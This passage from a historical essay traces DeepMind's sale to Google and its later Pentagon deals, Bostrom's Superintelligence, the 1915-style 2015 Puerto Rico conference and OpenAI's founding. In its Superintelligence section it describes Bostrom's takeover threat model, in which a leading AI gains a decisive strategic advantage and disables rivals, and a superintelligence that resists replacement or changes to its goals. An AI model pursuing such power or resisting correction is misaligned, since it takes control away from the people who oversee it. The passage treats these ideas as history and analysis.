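Meanwhile Google had taken over part of the company. Suleyman ran a health division whose app, Streams, warned hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse. He had written in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services, and he appointed an independent panel to review the work. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the division would move to Google. It had given its partner hospitals three days' notice, and said no contract would move without their consent. One member of the panel, Mike Bracken,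 had already resigned because he thought it was there for show. Its chairman, Julian Huppert, disagreed, and said the panel could speak openly because its members had no duty of confidentiality. Both may have been right, since the panel could criticise the move but not stop it.

Hassabis told Mallaby that he had at first wanted safety to be "trustless", meaning that it would not depend on anyone's good character. After the failure, he decided instead to work on "creating real trust" inside Google and to be included when safety questions came up. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put him in charge of both.

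### What happened to the ban on military use

The ban on military use of DeepMind's technology lasted longer than the ethics board. In 2018 Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman and DeepMind signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. That year, under pressure from its employees, Google adopted principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms, and it withdrew from bidding for a $10 billion military contract.

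By 2024 some of DeepMind's staff believed that its technology was reaching armies through Google's cloud business. In a letter, they asked the company's leaders to investigate, cut off military users and set up a new body to prevent military use. The founders had negotiated similar oversight ten years earlier. Google told Time that its contract with the Israeli government did not cover classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. Three months after the letter circulated, four people with knowledge of the matter said that Google had done nothing the staff had asked for.

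On 4 February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote a post announcing new principles for Google that dropped the bans on weapons and surveillance. He later said that "nothing's changed about our principles". Alex Turner, who was a research scientist at DeepMind, argues in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (2026) that the post and this statement cannot both be true. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and Turner spent the spring of 2026 trying to keep some limits in place. He wrote 25 pages of contract language and oversight rules and sent them to Hassabis, who passed them to senior policy staff. The staff never gave Turner an assessment.

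Google signed a classified agreement with the Pentagon in April. TokenFeed's *Google gives the Pentagon its AI with a polite note attached*, summarising a report in The Information based on one anonymous source, says that the limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons are not legally enforceable and that Google cannot veto lawful operational decisions. Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* makes the same complaint about the contract's "should not" wording. On 1 May the US Department of War named Google as one of eight companies whose AI it would use on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

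More than 600 Google employees had signed a letter against the deal (Fortune, 2026), and DeepMind staff turned to a trade union to try to end both American and Israeli military use. Turner left in June. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) stresses that she left over existing military contracts, not fear of an AI apocalypse. Twelve years after the sale, people were defending the founders' terms because of worries quite different from the founders' own.

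Turner acknowledges that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, and he takes this as a sign that its ethics review can sometimes block a project. But he doubts that the review can do much under the classified agreement, because the Pentagon does not have to tell Google how it uses the models.

### Why the terms did not hold

The founders had the most bargaining power just before they signed, when Google was competing with other companies to buy DeepMind. Afterwards they could do little to pressure Google except threaten to leave. They had also become Google executives, so the people with the best claim to enforce Google's promise worked for Google. Because the contract was secret, employees could not cite its text or take it to court. Nobody outside the two companies can tell whether the military clause expired, the founders waived it, or Google stopped honouring it.

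Musk's and Tallinn's shares gave no protection either, because investors lose their rights in a company when somebody else buys it. A stronger arrangement would have given an outside body the right to see the contract and to sue, and a veto that did not depend on anyone declaring AGI.

DeepMind's best reply is that Google would probably not have agreed to that, and that the alternatives in 2014 were worse. Facebook was offering money, and Musk's offer might have collapsed. The terms Hassabis won seem to have had some effect for years. Hodson found in 2019 that Google had so far interfered little, and the public ban on weapons work survived until 2025. Hassabis also thinks that a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing" in a crisis, and his experience with the one board he tried gives that view some support. By staying, he gained charge of Google's whole AI effort, which gave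 him more influence than running a small laboratory that was running out of money. Independence would not necessarily have kept DeepMind out of military work either, since OpenAI signed a similar deal with the Pentagon.

This argument is a better defense of the sale than of what came later. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, and the government ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products, so refusal was possible but had serious consequences. Turner argues that an executive who takes part in the decisions faces the same crisis as a board member would, with his shares, friendships and reputation tied to the company. He concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but notes that the agreement contains no binding concession to the staff who objected. A board with outside members might also have approved the agreement, but it would have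 had to vote on it.

In July 2026 Hassabis himself proposed an outside body, an American standards organisation to which the leading companies would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a commentary on the proposal, welcomes it as far better than nothing but argues that such a body also needs a government regulator above it. Turner wants binding contracts, independent auditors and review bodies that a company cannot quietly dissolve, and eventually a law.

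## Superintelligence and the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of advanced AI, came out in the summer of 2014, about six months after Google bought DeepMind against Musk's wishes. Bostrom wrote mostly about the control problem, or how to control a machine far more intelligent than its makers. He expected humanity to get only one chance at it, because such a machine would stop anyone from replacing it or changing its goals. He also discussed who might build the machine first and how competition would affect their caution. Those chapters matter most here because two of his readers, Musk and Sam Altman, helped start OpenAI the next year.

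Goertzel (2015), in an essay also titled *Superintelligence*, thought Yudkowsky had already stated all the big ideas in Bostrom's book. In his view, Bostrom added the detail and rigour of an academic philosopher, which made the ideas hard for a sober reader to dismiss. Goertzel complained that both men often wrote as if they had shown a catastrophe was likely, when they had shown only that it was possible.

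In his acknowledgements, Bostrom thanked many people for "extensive discussions", including Yudkowsky, Tallinn, Christiano, Hassabis, Legg and Musk. So some of the people building or financing AI had talked with him about these questions before the book appeared.

### The value of being first

Bostrom called the transition from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence the takeoff. A fast takeoff would last hours, days or weeks, and a slow one many years or decades. He thought a slow takeoff was possible but less likely than a faster one. In his account, the speed at which a system improves equals the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. At first, people supply all the effort. The system later reaches what he called the crossover, when it begins to contribute more to its own improvement than people do. After that, each improvement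 adds to the effort behind the next.

He gave an example, in which I stands for the system's capability and c for the constant effort of the people working on it. The difficulty falls as the system becomes more capable. Before the system can help with the work, it improves at the rate

dI/dt = c × I

and doubles in capability every 18 months. At the crossover the system adds its own capability to the effort, so the rate becomes

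dI/dt = (c + I) × I

and the next doubling takes only 7.5 months. In just under 18 months the system is a thousand times as capable, and soon afterwards the formula runs off to infinity. No real system could do that, and Bostrom offered the example only as an illustration, since nobody knew how the difficulty would really change.

He also worried about a hardware overhang, meaning that computers might already be much more powerful than the first AGI needed. The system could then use the spare capacity at once and improve very suddenly. For this reason among others, he thought faster progress in computer chips was probably bad for humanity's long-term prospects.

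The speed of the takeoff determines how much a small lead matters. Bostrom looked at six military and space technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union had raced to develop, including the atomic bomb and the satellite. The gap between the two countries ranged from about one month to five years. If AI projects are a few months apart and the takeoff lasts a few weeks, the first project will finish its takeoff before the second begins.

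Even a takeoff lasting a year might let one project get far ahead of its rivals. Suppose that a project needs nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence, and that it starts six months ahead of its nearest rival. It would reach superintelligence three months before the rival reached the crossover. Bostrom thought the leader might then have a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to take over the world. It could disable its competitors and become what he called a singleton, a single agency that makes the world's most important decisions.

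Several people who took the book seriously doubted this part of it. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a generally admiring review, collected their objections. Robin Hanson thought intelligence was a collection of many separate skills, so a project would find no single place to improve it. The AI researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it improve faster. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, suspected that machines might run into a wall of complexity that also limits people and animals, which could explain why whales are not smarter than people despite their larger brains.

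In the comments on Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book, Christiano agreed that a very fast change in capability would give the leader a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised everyone else. Without such a change, he wrote, "I don't see much reason to think of AI as exceptional." He argued that a team with a billion-dollar budget could become 10,000 times more productive and still account for only a modest share of the world's output. He also thought governments would be more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than to let it take over.

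The case for starting a laboratory because the wrong people are ahead therefore depends heavily on how fast the takeoff is. If it is fast, a careless or selfish developer in the lead could do permanent harm before anyone reacts. If it is slow, other companies and governments will have time to catch up or step in, and a worried person has much less reason to start a laboratory.

### The danger of racing

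Bostrom used a simple model to show how a race to build the first superintelligence could make every team less careful. Ability and luck speed up a team's progress, while safety precautions slow it down. The fewer precautions the winner takes, the riskier its system is. If all the teams are equally able, the one that takes the fewest precautions wins. Each team knows this, so each cuts back, and in equilibrium they all take no precautions.

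*Superintelligence 28*, another post from the reading group, argues that this version goes too far. A team that spends nothing on safety will win a world worth nothing, so it would often prefer a smaller chance of winning something valuable. In many models, the teams would therefore spend something on safety, but too little.

In Bostrom's model, the race was less dangerous when the teams differed more in ability, because a team gained less by neglecting safety. It was more dangerous with five teams than with two, because each had a smaller chance of winning and therefore less to lose. It was also more dangerous, on average, when teams knew each other's positions. Teams took fewer risks if they had a stake in each other's success, so Bostrom recommended that competitors invest in one another or merge. Musk's and Tallinn's shares in DeepMind had given them a small stake of this kind until the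 sale to Google.

Fear of a rival can drive a race even when no real rival exists. Bostrom pointed out that the Allies built the atomic bomb as quickly as they did partly because they wrongly believed Germany might be close to having one. He also noted that showing an invention is possible can encourage others to develop it.

*Superintelligence 28* reproduces comments by Miles Brundage, who thought the model was too simple to fit reality well. He argued that companies were already competing commercially over AI, and that safety might not slow them down if customers preferred products they could trust. He also thought many researchers might care about safety, given how many publicly supported work on it by then.

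Bostrom wanted the projects to start cooperating early, while nobody yet knew who would win. He doubted that a formal worldwide collaboration was possible so soon, so he suggested that researchers adopt a "common good principle", under which people would develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He expected that a project would attract more supporters and fewer enemies if it convincingly promised to share its gains. He preferred broad collaborations, but conceded that a small project run by an altruist could in principle share the benefits just as fairly. He also warned that collaboration could be counterproductive if it sped up the research.

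The book also contained arguments for hurrying. Bostrom described one from the writings of Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology. In this argument, society needs a long time to prepare for a very dangerous technology, but it will take the danger seriously and start preparing only after a large effort to build the technology has begun. An effort that starts early will also take longer, because the tools are still primitive, so someone should start at once. Bostrom noted that a reason for going slowly had become a reason for hurrying, and he said he was not endorsing the argument. It resembles Legg's "chicken and egg" reason for building AGI.

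Another argument was that nearly everyone alive today will be dead within a century if nothing changes, and a friendly superintelligence might save them. Someone who cares mainly about the present generation therefore has a reason to accept some risk to get it sooner. Bostrom did not think this argument held from what he called the impersonal perspective, which also includes everyone who might live later.

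### Musk and Altman read the book

On 3 August 2014 Musk recommended the book on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In a second message that day he hoped that people were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but said this looked increasingly probable. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then loads a larger one. *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reprinted both messages. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* reports that in October Musk called for governments to start regulating AI. He had also recommended James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, another book about the dangers of AI, according to the same article.

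Musk feared AI before Bostrom's book was published. Hassabis had warned him about the danger in 2012, and Musk had quarrelled with Larry Page over it in 2013. Bostrom thanked Musk in the acknowledgements, so the two had talked before publication. The book probably gave Musk a respectable authority to cite, and his endorsement helped bring it to others in the technology industry.

The evidence of influence is stronger for Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator. In February 2015 he published two blog posts on what he called superhuman machine intelligence. In the first, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called it "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more likely to cause a disaster but less likely to kill everyone. He called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the subject.

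Altman's post follows the book's reasoning closely. He expected the danger to come from a machine that was indifferent to people. It might wipe them out because it could use their resources for some other goal, much as people wash their hands without hating the bacteria they kill. He thought progress might look slow and then "go vertical" once software could improve itself. He admitted he could not tell whether this was ten or a hundred years away, but called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to ignore the threat because it seemed distant.

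In the second post, Altman asked governments, starting with the American one, to regulate the technology through a new agency. Regulators would look for groups training or using such a system, and companies would periodically show them what their systems could do. Past a certain point, developers might have to work only on computers with no outside connections, let outsiders review parts of their code, and have a person approve each step of a program's self-improvement. Altman doubted that these measures would prevent anything except accidents.

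Altman also wanted rules for the first superhuman system. It must not harm humanity, and it should otherwise do nothing except watch for other such systems, without acting against them. Bostrom's singleton, by contrast, might disable its rivals. Altman admitted that nobody knew how to write his rules into a machine. He also wanted the government to give generous funding to groups that complied with the regulations, especially for safety research.

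Two remarks in the second post suggest why he might later want to start a laboratory. He thought regulation should ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", because a great deal might depend on the first system. He also expected a very clever group with a lot of money to build it. He did not propose starting such a group there, but by May he was emailing Musk about one.

Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts of the posts, and singled out Dario Amodei. Two of the others were Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who led MIRI until that year. So three of the seven came from the circle already arguing about AI risk. Altman may have learned as much from talking to them as from the book, and the two influences are hard to separate. He also already knew something about AI from working in Stanford's AI laboratory as a student.

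Most AI researchers were less impressed than Musk and Altman. *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom (Khatchadourian, 2015), reported that many prominent researchers found his basic views implausible or a distraction, partly because robots could barely open doors. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". Outside the field, Bill Gates recommended *Superintelligence*, and some admirers compared it to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book about pesticides.

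### Three days in San Juan

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit based in Boston, wanted to bring these groups together. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, had founded it in 2014 with Tallinn and three others. Its first conference, The Future of AI, ran from 2 to 5 January 2015 in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Tallinn paid for it jointly with FLI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge institute he had also helped found.

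According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the scientific organising committee had eleven members. Four were from Google, whose researchers' progress worried Musk. They were DeepMind's founders, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, and Google's director of research, Peter Norvig. Eric Horvitz was from Microsoft. Most of the others were professors, among them Stuart Russell, who had written the standard AI textbook with Norvig.

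FLI kept journalists out and asked participants not to repeat what others said without permission. The programme alternated talks with long afternoon breaks on the beach. On the morning of 4 January, Hassabis was one of three speakers on how and when people might create human-level AI. That afternoon's session asked whether an intelligence explosion was "science or fiction". Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, spoke. FLI later posted slides from all of them except Musk. Legg and Yudkowsky were on the panel with Vernor Vinge, the novelist who had popularised the idea of the Singularity.

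Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, wrote in *An Astounding Year* (2015) that he had arrived expecting to defend the idea that superintelligent machines were a serious risk. Instead, he found that people quickly agreed that hard problems lay ahead and wanted to work on them together. He called the conference the turning point for the field, in which fewer than five people had been working full-time on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) six months earlier. Soares published this the day before MIRI began its summer fundraiser, so he had a reason to stress the momentum. But the conference did produce a document that many AI researchers were willing to sign.

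The open letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and the longer list of research priorities accompanying it cited much of MIRI's work. According to FLI's review of its first full year (Conn, 2015), essentially everyone at the conference had signed by the end. Thousands of others signed later, including Stephen Hawking and the heads of AI research at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. The letter was easy to support because it called for more research without asking anyone to build AI more slowly. Signatories may have had different concerns in mind, from self-driving cars to human extinction.

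Tallinn compared the new work to launching a rocket, where the first challenge is "to maximize acceleration" but one also has to think about steering once the rocket picks up speed. FLI published the comparison in its grants announcement, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015). At least in public, one of the community's main donors was presenting safety as something to add to fast progress.

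### Musk's $10 million

At the end of the conference, Musk announced that he would give FLI $10 million for safety research, about ten times what MIRI spent in a year. The public learned of the gift on 15 January, when *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quoted his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important."

FLI invited applications from 22 January (Galef, 2015, *January 2015 Newsletter*). Almost 300 teams applied, and on 1 July FLI chose 37 of them to share about $7 million. Musk supplied $6 million of that and left $4 million for later rounds. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Amodei helped Open Philanthropy review the first round of applications.

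Bostrom received the largest award that MIRI's account mentions, $1.5 million for a centre to study the geopolitical problems of powerful AI. MIRI received $300,000. Stuart Russell, Owain Evans of Oxford and Christiano led projects on how a machine might learn what people value, in Russell's case by watching their behaviour. Thomas Dietterich, president of the main scientific society for AI, studied how a system could recognise situations its designers had not foreseen. At Carnegie Mellon, Manuela Veloso worked on robots that explain their decisions. Some grants were much smaller. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported that her forecasting project had received $49,310. Together with another, smaller grant, this was enough to pay a part-time researcher for about a year.

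Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) praised the proposals and the judges but listed several problems. Musk had required FLI to spend his money evenly over three years, which made shorter projects hard to fund. FLI had also told applicants that small requests were more likely to succeed. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out, and Open Philanthropy thought this might partly explain why few of the funded projects dealt with deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. DeepMind already used deep learning, and OpenAI would soon build its systems on it.

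The grants probably did little to speed up AI. They averaged about $190,000 per team for up to three years, and much of the money went to theory, law, economics or forecasting. Any speedup from the conference probably came through the people who met there.

### Did the conference lead to OpenAI?

The group photograph is the best evidence of who attended. FLI's caption names 79 people, and Conn puts the attendance at about 80, so anyone missing from the photograph probably did not attend. Musk appears in it, as does Ilya Sutskever, a Google researcher who had helped create AlexNet and would become OpenAI's first research director. Christiano, who later worked at OpenAI, also appears. Altman, Amodei and Karnofsky do not, nor does Greg Brockman, the engineer who became OpenAI's first chief technology officer.

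Sutskever stayed in touch with FLI. On 29 June, about six months before he left Google, he spoke with Russell, Tallinn and the computer scientist Murray Shanahan at a dinner the institute held in San Francisco. This shows that he was willing to associate himself publicly with concern about AI before OpenAI existed, but not that he and Musk discussed a laboratory, or even talked to each other, in San Juan. A well-funded new laboratory would have wanted to hire a co-creator of AlexNet in any case.

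Musk also had his own reasons to want a competitor to Google, having quarreled with Page and failed to buy DeepMind. When he left San Juan, he was offering money for academic research and had not publicly proposed building anything. Altman's posts, published about six weeks later, praised Bostrom's book but did not mention the conference.

Conn published her review on 31 December 2015, about three weeks after OpenAI's launch. She credited the Puerto Rico meeting with leading to Musk's grants and inspiring an open letter by economists, but she did not mention OpenAI. She was listing FLI's achievements, so the omission suggests that FLI did not then count OpenAI among them. However, FLI might have had reasons not to claim a part in founding a competitor to DeepMind, whose founders had helped to organise the conference.

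*Superintelligence*'s influence on Altman is well documented, but the conference's role in founding OpenAI is inferred from who attended. The conference may have helped Musk recruit people or persuaded him that serious researchers shared his worries, but he would probably have wanted a rival to Google even without it.

Readers could also take the book as a reason either to cooperate or to compete. Someone who believed that the first project might gain permanent control, and that Google was ahead, could follow Bostrom and try to bring the projects together. The conference was a modest attempt to do that. But someone who held the same beliefs and did not trust Google's leaders to keep a bargain could see them as a reason to start another laboratory. In Bostrom's model, adding a team makes the race more dangerous.

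Defenders of a new laboratory can answer that the model compares teams only by their ability and caution, and leaves out whether one winner would use its power better than another. If Page really did not mind machines replacing people, a more careful competitor might be worth some extra haste. But every new team can believe itself to be the careful one, and the leader may speed up once it has a competitor. Musk seems to have been drawn to both conclusions. In 2015 he paid for Bostrom's new centre and also helped to found OpenAI, which some people in the safety community later accused of breaking the cooperation that had begun in San Juan.

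## The founding of OpenAI in 2015

Three months after calling superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk to propose building it. Musk's later lawsuit against Altman made that email and many others public, so OpenAI's founding can be traced almost week by week, unlike DeepMind's. The record has gaps, and each side has published what helps its case, but the 2015 messages were written before the legal dispute began.

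### From the first email to the launch

On the evening of 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator, the startup investor he ran, should begin a "Manhattan Project for AI". He suggested that a non-profit hold the technology on behalf of the world and that the staff be paid as if they had joined a successful startup. Altman believed he could recruit many of the fifty or so best people, and he promised to support all regulation. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

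Altman sent Musk a fuller plan on 24 June. The laboratory would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he thought was the safest version of the future. Safety would be a "first-class requirement". He wanted to start with seven to ten people in a spare building in Mountain View. The project's five governors would be Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz (who funded Open Philanthropy) and Altman himself. They would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when that wasn't obvious. The researchers would receive shares in Y Combinator, so their wealth would not depend on what they built. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

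Altman gave safety one sentence and did not say what it would require. He was more specific about regulation, which he had publicly asked for in February. He and Musk had discussed a letter on the subject, but Altman now wanted to hold it back until the laboratory was running, when he expected more people to support it. He may have been right, but the plan put building AI ahead of asking governments to control it.

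In July, Musk had dinner with Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. According to OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk (2025), they mainly discussed whether a new project could catch up with DeepMind and keep pace. Altman and Brockman decided to go ahead immediately afterwards, and by November they had made offers to a founding team.

Altman described a safety rule in an email of 20 November 2015, which OpenAI (2024) published in December 2024. He, Musk and Sutskever would sit on the board and elect two outsiders. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and the researchers' contracts would refer to the rule. This was the most concrete safety measure in the 2015 correspondence, but it covered only release, so the staff could have built something dangerous without the board's consent. It also relied on somebody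 recognising the danger. DeepMind's agreement with Google had a similar gap.

Musk's reply did not mention the safety rule. He wanted the laboratory to be independent of Y Combinator, and he thought an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit would probably work better than a non-profit alone. OpenAI's lawyers later emphasized that remark.

By 8 December Musk and Altman were editing the opening of the public announcement. Musk said its whole point was to attract top talent. In both his draft and Altman's revision, OpenAI promised to benefit humanity without having to make money and warned against leaving AI's power in a few hands, but neither version mentioned safety.

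OpenAI launched on 11 December, during NIPS, the main machine learning conference. That morning Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone on the team, and he told Musk that its people were "literally cornering" researchers at the conference. Altman proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk asked whether Sutskever had given a firm yes, and Altman said Sutskever had just given his word. The next day the founders added $100,000 to the team's salaries of $175,000 and asked each person to promise to ignore all counteroffers.

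### The billion dollars

Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. In November Musk told them to announce far more, to avoid "sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. He suggested $1 billion and promised to cover whatever nobody else provided. OpenAI announced a $1 billion commitment, with Peter Thiel and Reid Hoffman among its backers.

OpenAI never received most of the money announced. OpenAI (2024) reported receiving less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, roughly 13 cents for each dollar announced. Musk had written on X in 2023 that he gave $100 million, but under questioning in court he said he had contributed $38 million "in strict monetary terms", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). He added that he had also given his reputation and ideas, and that OpenAI would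 not exist without him.

OpenAI's lawyers describe the whole billion as Musk's pledge, but his email reads more like a guarantee of other people's pledges. In late 2017, according to Brockman's notes of a conversation published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk complained that he had not expected to supply 70% of the cash and that people named on the website had given nothing. But he had promised to cover any shortfall, and by then he had also withheld his own money during a dispute over control, while Hoffman covered the salaries.

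The shortfall did not matter much at first. In July 2017 OpenAI had 55 staff and a cluster of 600 graphics processors, the chips used to train neural networks. Sutskever estimated that expanding it to 5,000 would cost at most $12 million, plus $5–6 million in running costs over the following year. By the end of 2017, however, Brockman estimated that the laboratory could need up to $150 million for 2018, more than the roughly $135 million the non-profit had raised in total by 2024. So the promised billion probably helped mainly with recruitment, by making a new laboratory look able to compete with Google.

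OpenAI also needed help from a large company within a year of its founding. In September 2016 Altman sent Musk draft terms under which Microsoft would supply $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, and OpenAI would help promote Microsoft's cloud service.

### "If it's going to happen anyway"

Altman's email of 25 May contains the case for OpenAI in a few lines. With the missing steps filled in, it goes roughly like this:

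1. Nobody can stop humanity from developing AGI.
2. Somebody will therefore build it first, and at present that will probably be Google.
3. It matters a great deal who builds it first.
4. A non-profit with the right people would do it better than Google.
5. Starting one therefore makes a good outcome more likely.

Altman's opening claim is plausible, but less follows from it than he suggested. Even if nobody can stop a technology, people may still be able to delay it or set conditions on it. Suppose AGI would arrive in 2045 without OpenAI and in 2035 with it. Somebody was going to build it anyway, but the world would still have lost ten years to prepare. Altman had considered delay in February, when he wanted regulation to slow some developers down.

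Google did have a lead in AI. Musk later testified that it then had all the money, computers and talent (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's AGI project, took the danger at least as seriously as Altman did and had bargained for an ethics board. To prefer a new laboratory, the founders had to believe either that Google's leaders would overrule Hassabis or that he was himself a threat. Google's later refusal to let DeepMind become semi-independent gave the first belief some support. Musk's emails show that he also held the second.

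The claim that it matters who is first also fits poorly with OpenAI's plan to spread AI widely. In Bostrom's account, a small lead is decisive when the takeoff is fast. OpenAI's plan relied on many systems of similar strength keeping one another in check, which works only if the takeoff is slow, and in that case there is much less need to beat Google. The founders could have replied that they expected something in between, with progress too gradual for a lead of a few weeks to be decisive but fast enough for one company to dominate if nobody challenged it for years. That would justify a second strong laboratory but would not require it to be first, which is what Altman had proposed.

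The last step assumes that nobody else's behaviour would change. DeepMind responded before OpenAI launched, by trying to outbid it for staff. Higher salaries don't by themselves speed up research, but they draw people into a field, and OpenAI then had to produce impressive results to keep its recruits. In February 2016 Musk wanted something significant within six to nine months so that leading researchers would "sit up and take notice". In Bostrom's model of a race, an additional team makes the others less careful in this way.

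The argument has some merit. If AGI was coming, worried people who stayed out would have left it to people who worried less. Altman had asked for a regulator, and governments showed no sign of creating one. He also could not have known in 2015 that OpenAI would become a leader in the field, and Musk gave it no chance three years later. The argument would have been more convincing if the founders had said what evidence would make them slow down, or what they would do if their entry made the race worse. They discussed neither in their 2015 emails.

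### The dispute over openness

When OpenAI launched, Musk and Altman gave an interview to the journalist Steven Levy. Altman expected OpenAI's systems to surpass human intelligence, but said that anything it developed would be available to everyone. Levy asked whether this would also help "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most people are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He thought a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else would be much more dangerous.

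Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the best-known rationalist writers, published *Should AI Be Open?* on his blog Slate Star Codex six days after the launch. He asked readers to imagine that in 1920 a few worried people set out to stop any one country from monopolising the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that anybody can make from car parts, but that destroys half the world if the maker gets a detail wrong, and they send the instructions to every household.

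Alexander thought Levy's question missed the main danger. If Dr. Evil could control a superintelligence at all, that would already be better than people had a right to expect. Alexander was more afraid of a developer he called Dr. Amoral, who doesn't worry about safety. A careful developer, Dr. Good, spends years testing, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. People had hoped that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and give him an advantage. But if Dr. Good publishes everything and then stops to test it, Dr. Amoral can download the work and run it, so the pace would depend on the most careless person in the world.

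He conceded that openness made sense if progress was slow and AI easy to control. He considered the harms a monopoly might do in that case and found none comparable to extinction. He pointed out that competitors had overtaken Microsoft and that governments break up companies that grow too strong, and he thought even a world run by Larry Page would be better than one without people. This is the weakest part of the essay, because he gave little thought to how long a ruler with an obedient superintelligence might stay in power. Sharing work also does little harm while that work is far from dangerous, and in 2016 OpenAI had nothing anyone could have turned into a superintelligence.

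On 2 January 2016 someone wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI would not "magically solve the safety problem" and might increase the risk. The sender, whose name is redacted in the court's copy, linked to Alexander's essay and asked for counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Sutskever replied in under an hour.

Sutskever summarised Alexander's scenario accurately and did not dispute it. He wrote that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. The "Open" in OpenAI, he said, meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was the right policy in the short and perhaps medium term, "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup" to the email.

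This was a sensible answer to Alexander, but it gave up much of what had distinguished OpenAI from Google. Less than a month earlier, Altman had presented openness as a safeguard against any one system standing alone. If OpenAI kept its most powerful methods to itself, the public would have to trust OpenAI to share the benefits, much as they would have to trust Google. Sutskever also did not say who would decide when AI was close enough for OpenAI to become less open.

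The founders did not hide the change completely. In its certificate of incorporation, OpenAI promised only to seek to open-source technology "where applicable". In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for Wired magazine saying it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately, and Musk approved it. But when OpenAI quoted Sutskever's email in 2024 to show that Musk had agreed to less openness, the quotation in the main text of its post ended just before the remark about recruitment.

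### The charge that OpenAI broke the peace

Yudkowsky has since claimed that OpenAI's launch destroyed a growing spirit of cooperation. Some cooperation had existed: eleven months before the launch, Musk, Sutskever and DeepMind's founders all took part in the San Juan conference. By June Musk had agreed to help govern a competitor to DeepMind, though he still hosted DeepMind's safety council in August. By December Altman was telling him that DeepMind planned "to go to war".

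Alexander was also dismayed at the time. He wrote that he had hoped everyone involved would be "good cooperators" and had guessed wrong. But he didn't think OpenAI had started the race, and on his account cooperation was failing before the launch. People in the field had told him that several teams were already moving faster than expected, and he wondered whether people who wanted some safety research to survive had founded OpenAI out of desperation.

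Hoping to avoid a fight, Brockman told Musk in November 2015 that he wanted OpenAI to enter the field as "a neutral group", collaborate widely, and make people talk about humanity winning instead of any one company. In April 2016, in a reply intended for a journalist, Musk said that people should approach AI with caution and make sure that no one company or person controlled it, and added, "That is why we created OpenAI." Both views depend on the assumption that Google's lead was a bigger danger than a race with Google.

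In private, Musk wrote about other AI organisations as competitors. On the day OpenAI launched, he told the new staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned" by organisations they knew well. Two months later he wrote that without the best people they would "get whipped by Deepmind". OpenAI's founding plausibly soured relations between people who had sat on the same panels, but it probably didn't end an arrangement strong enough to slow anyone down. The San Juan letter committed nobody to anything, and Musk had already tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind.

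### Two stories about Musk's reasons

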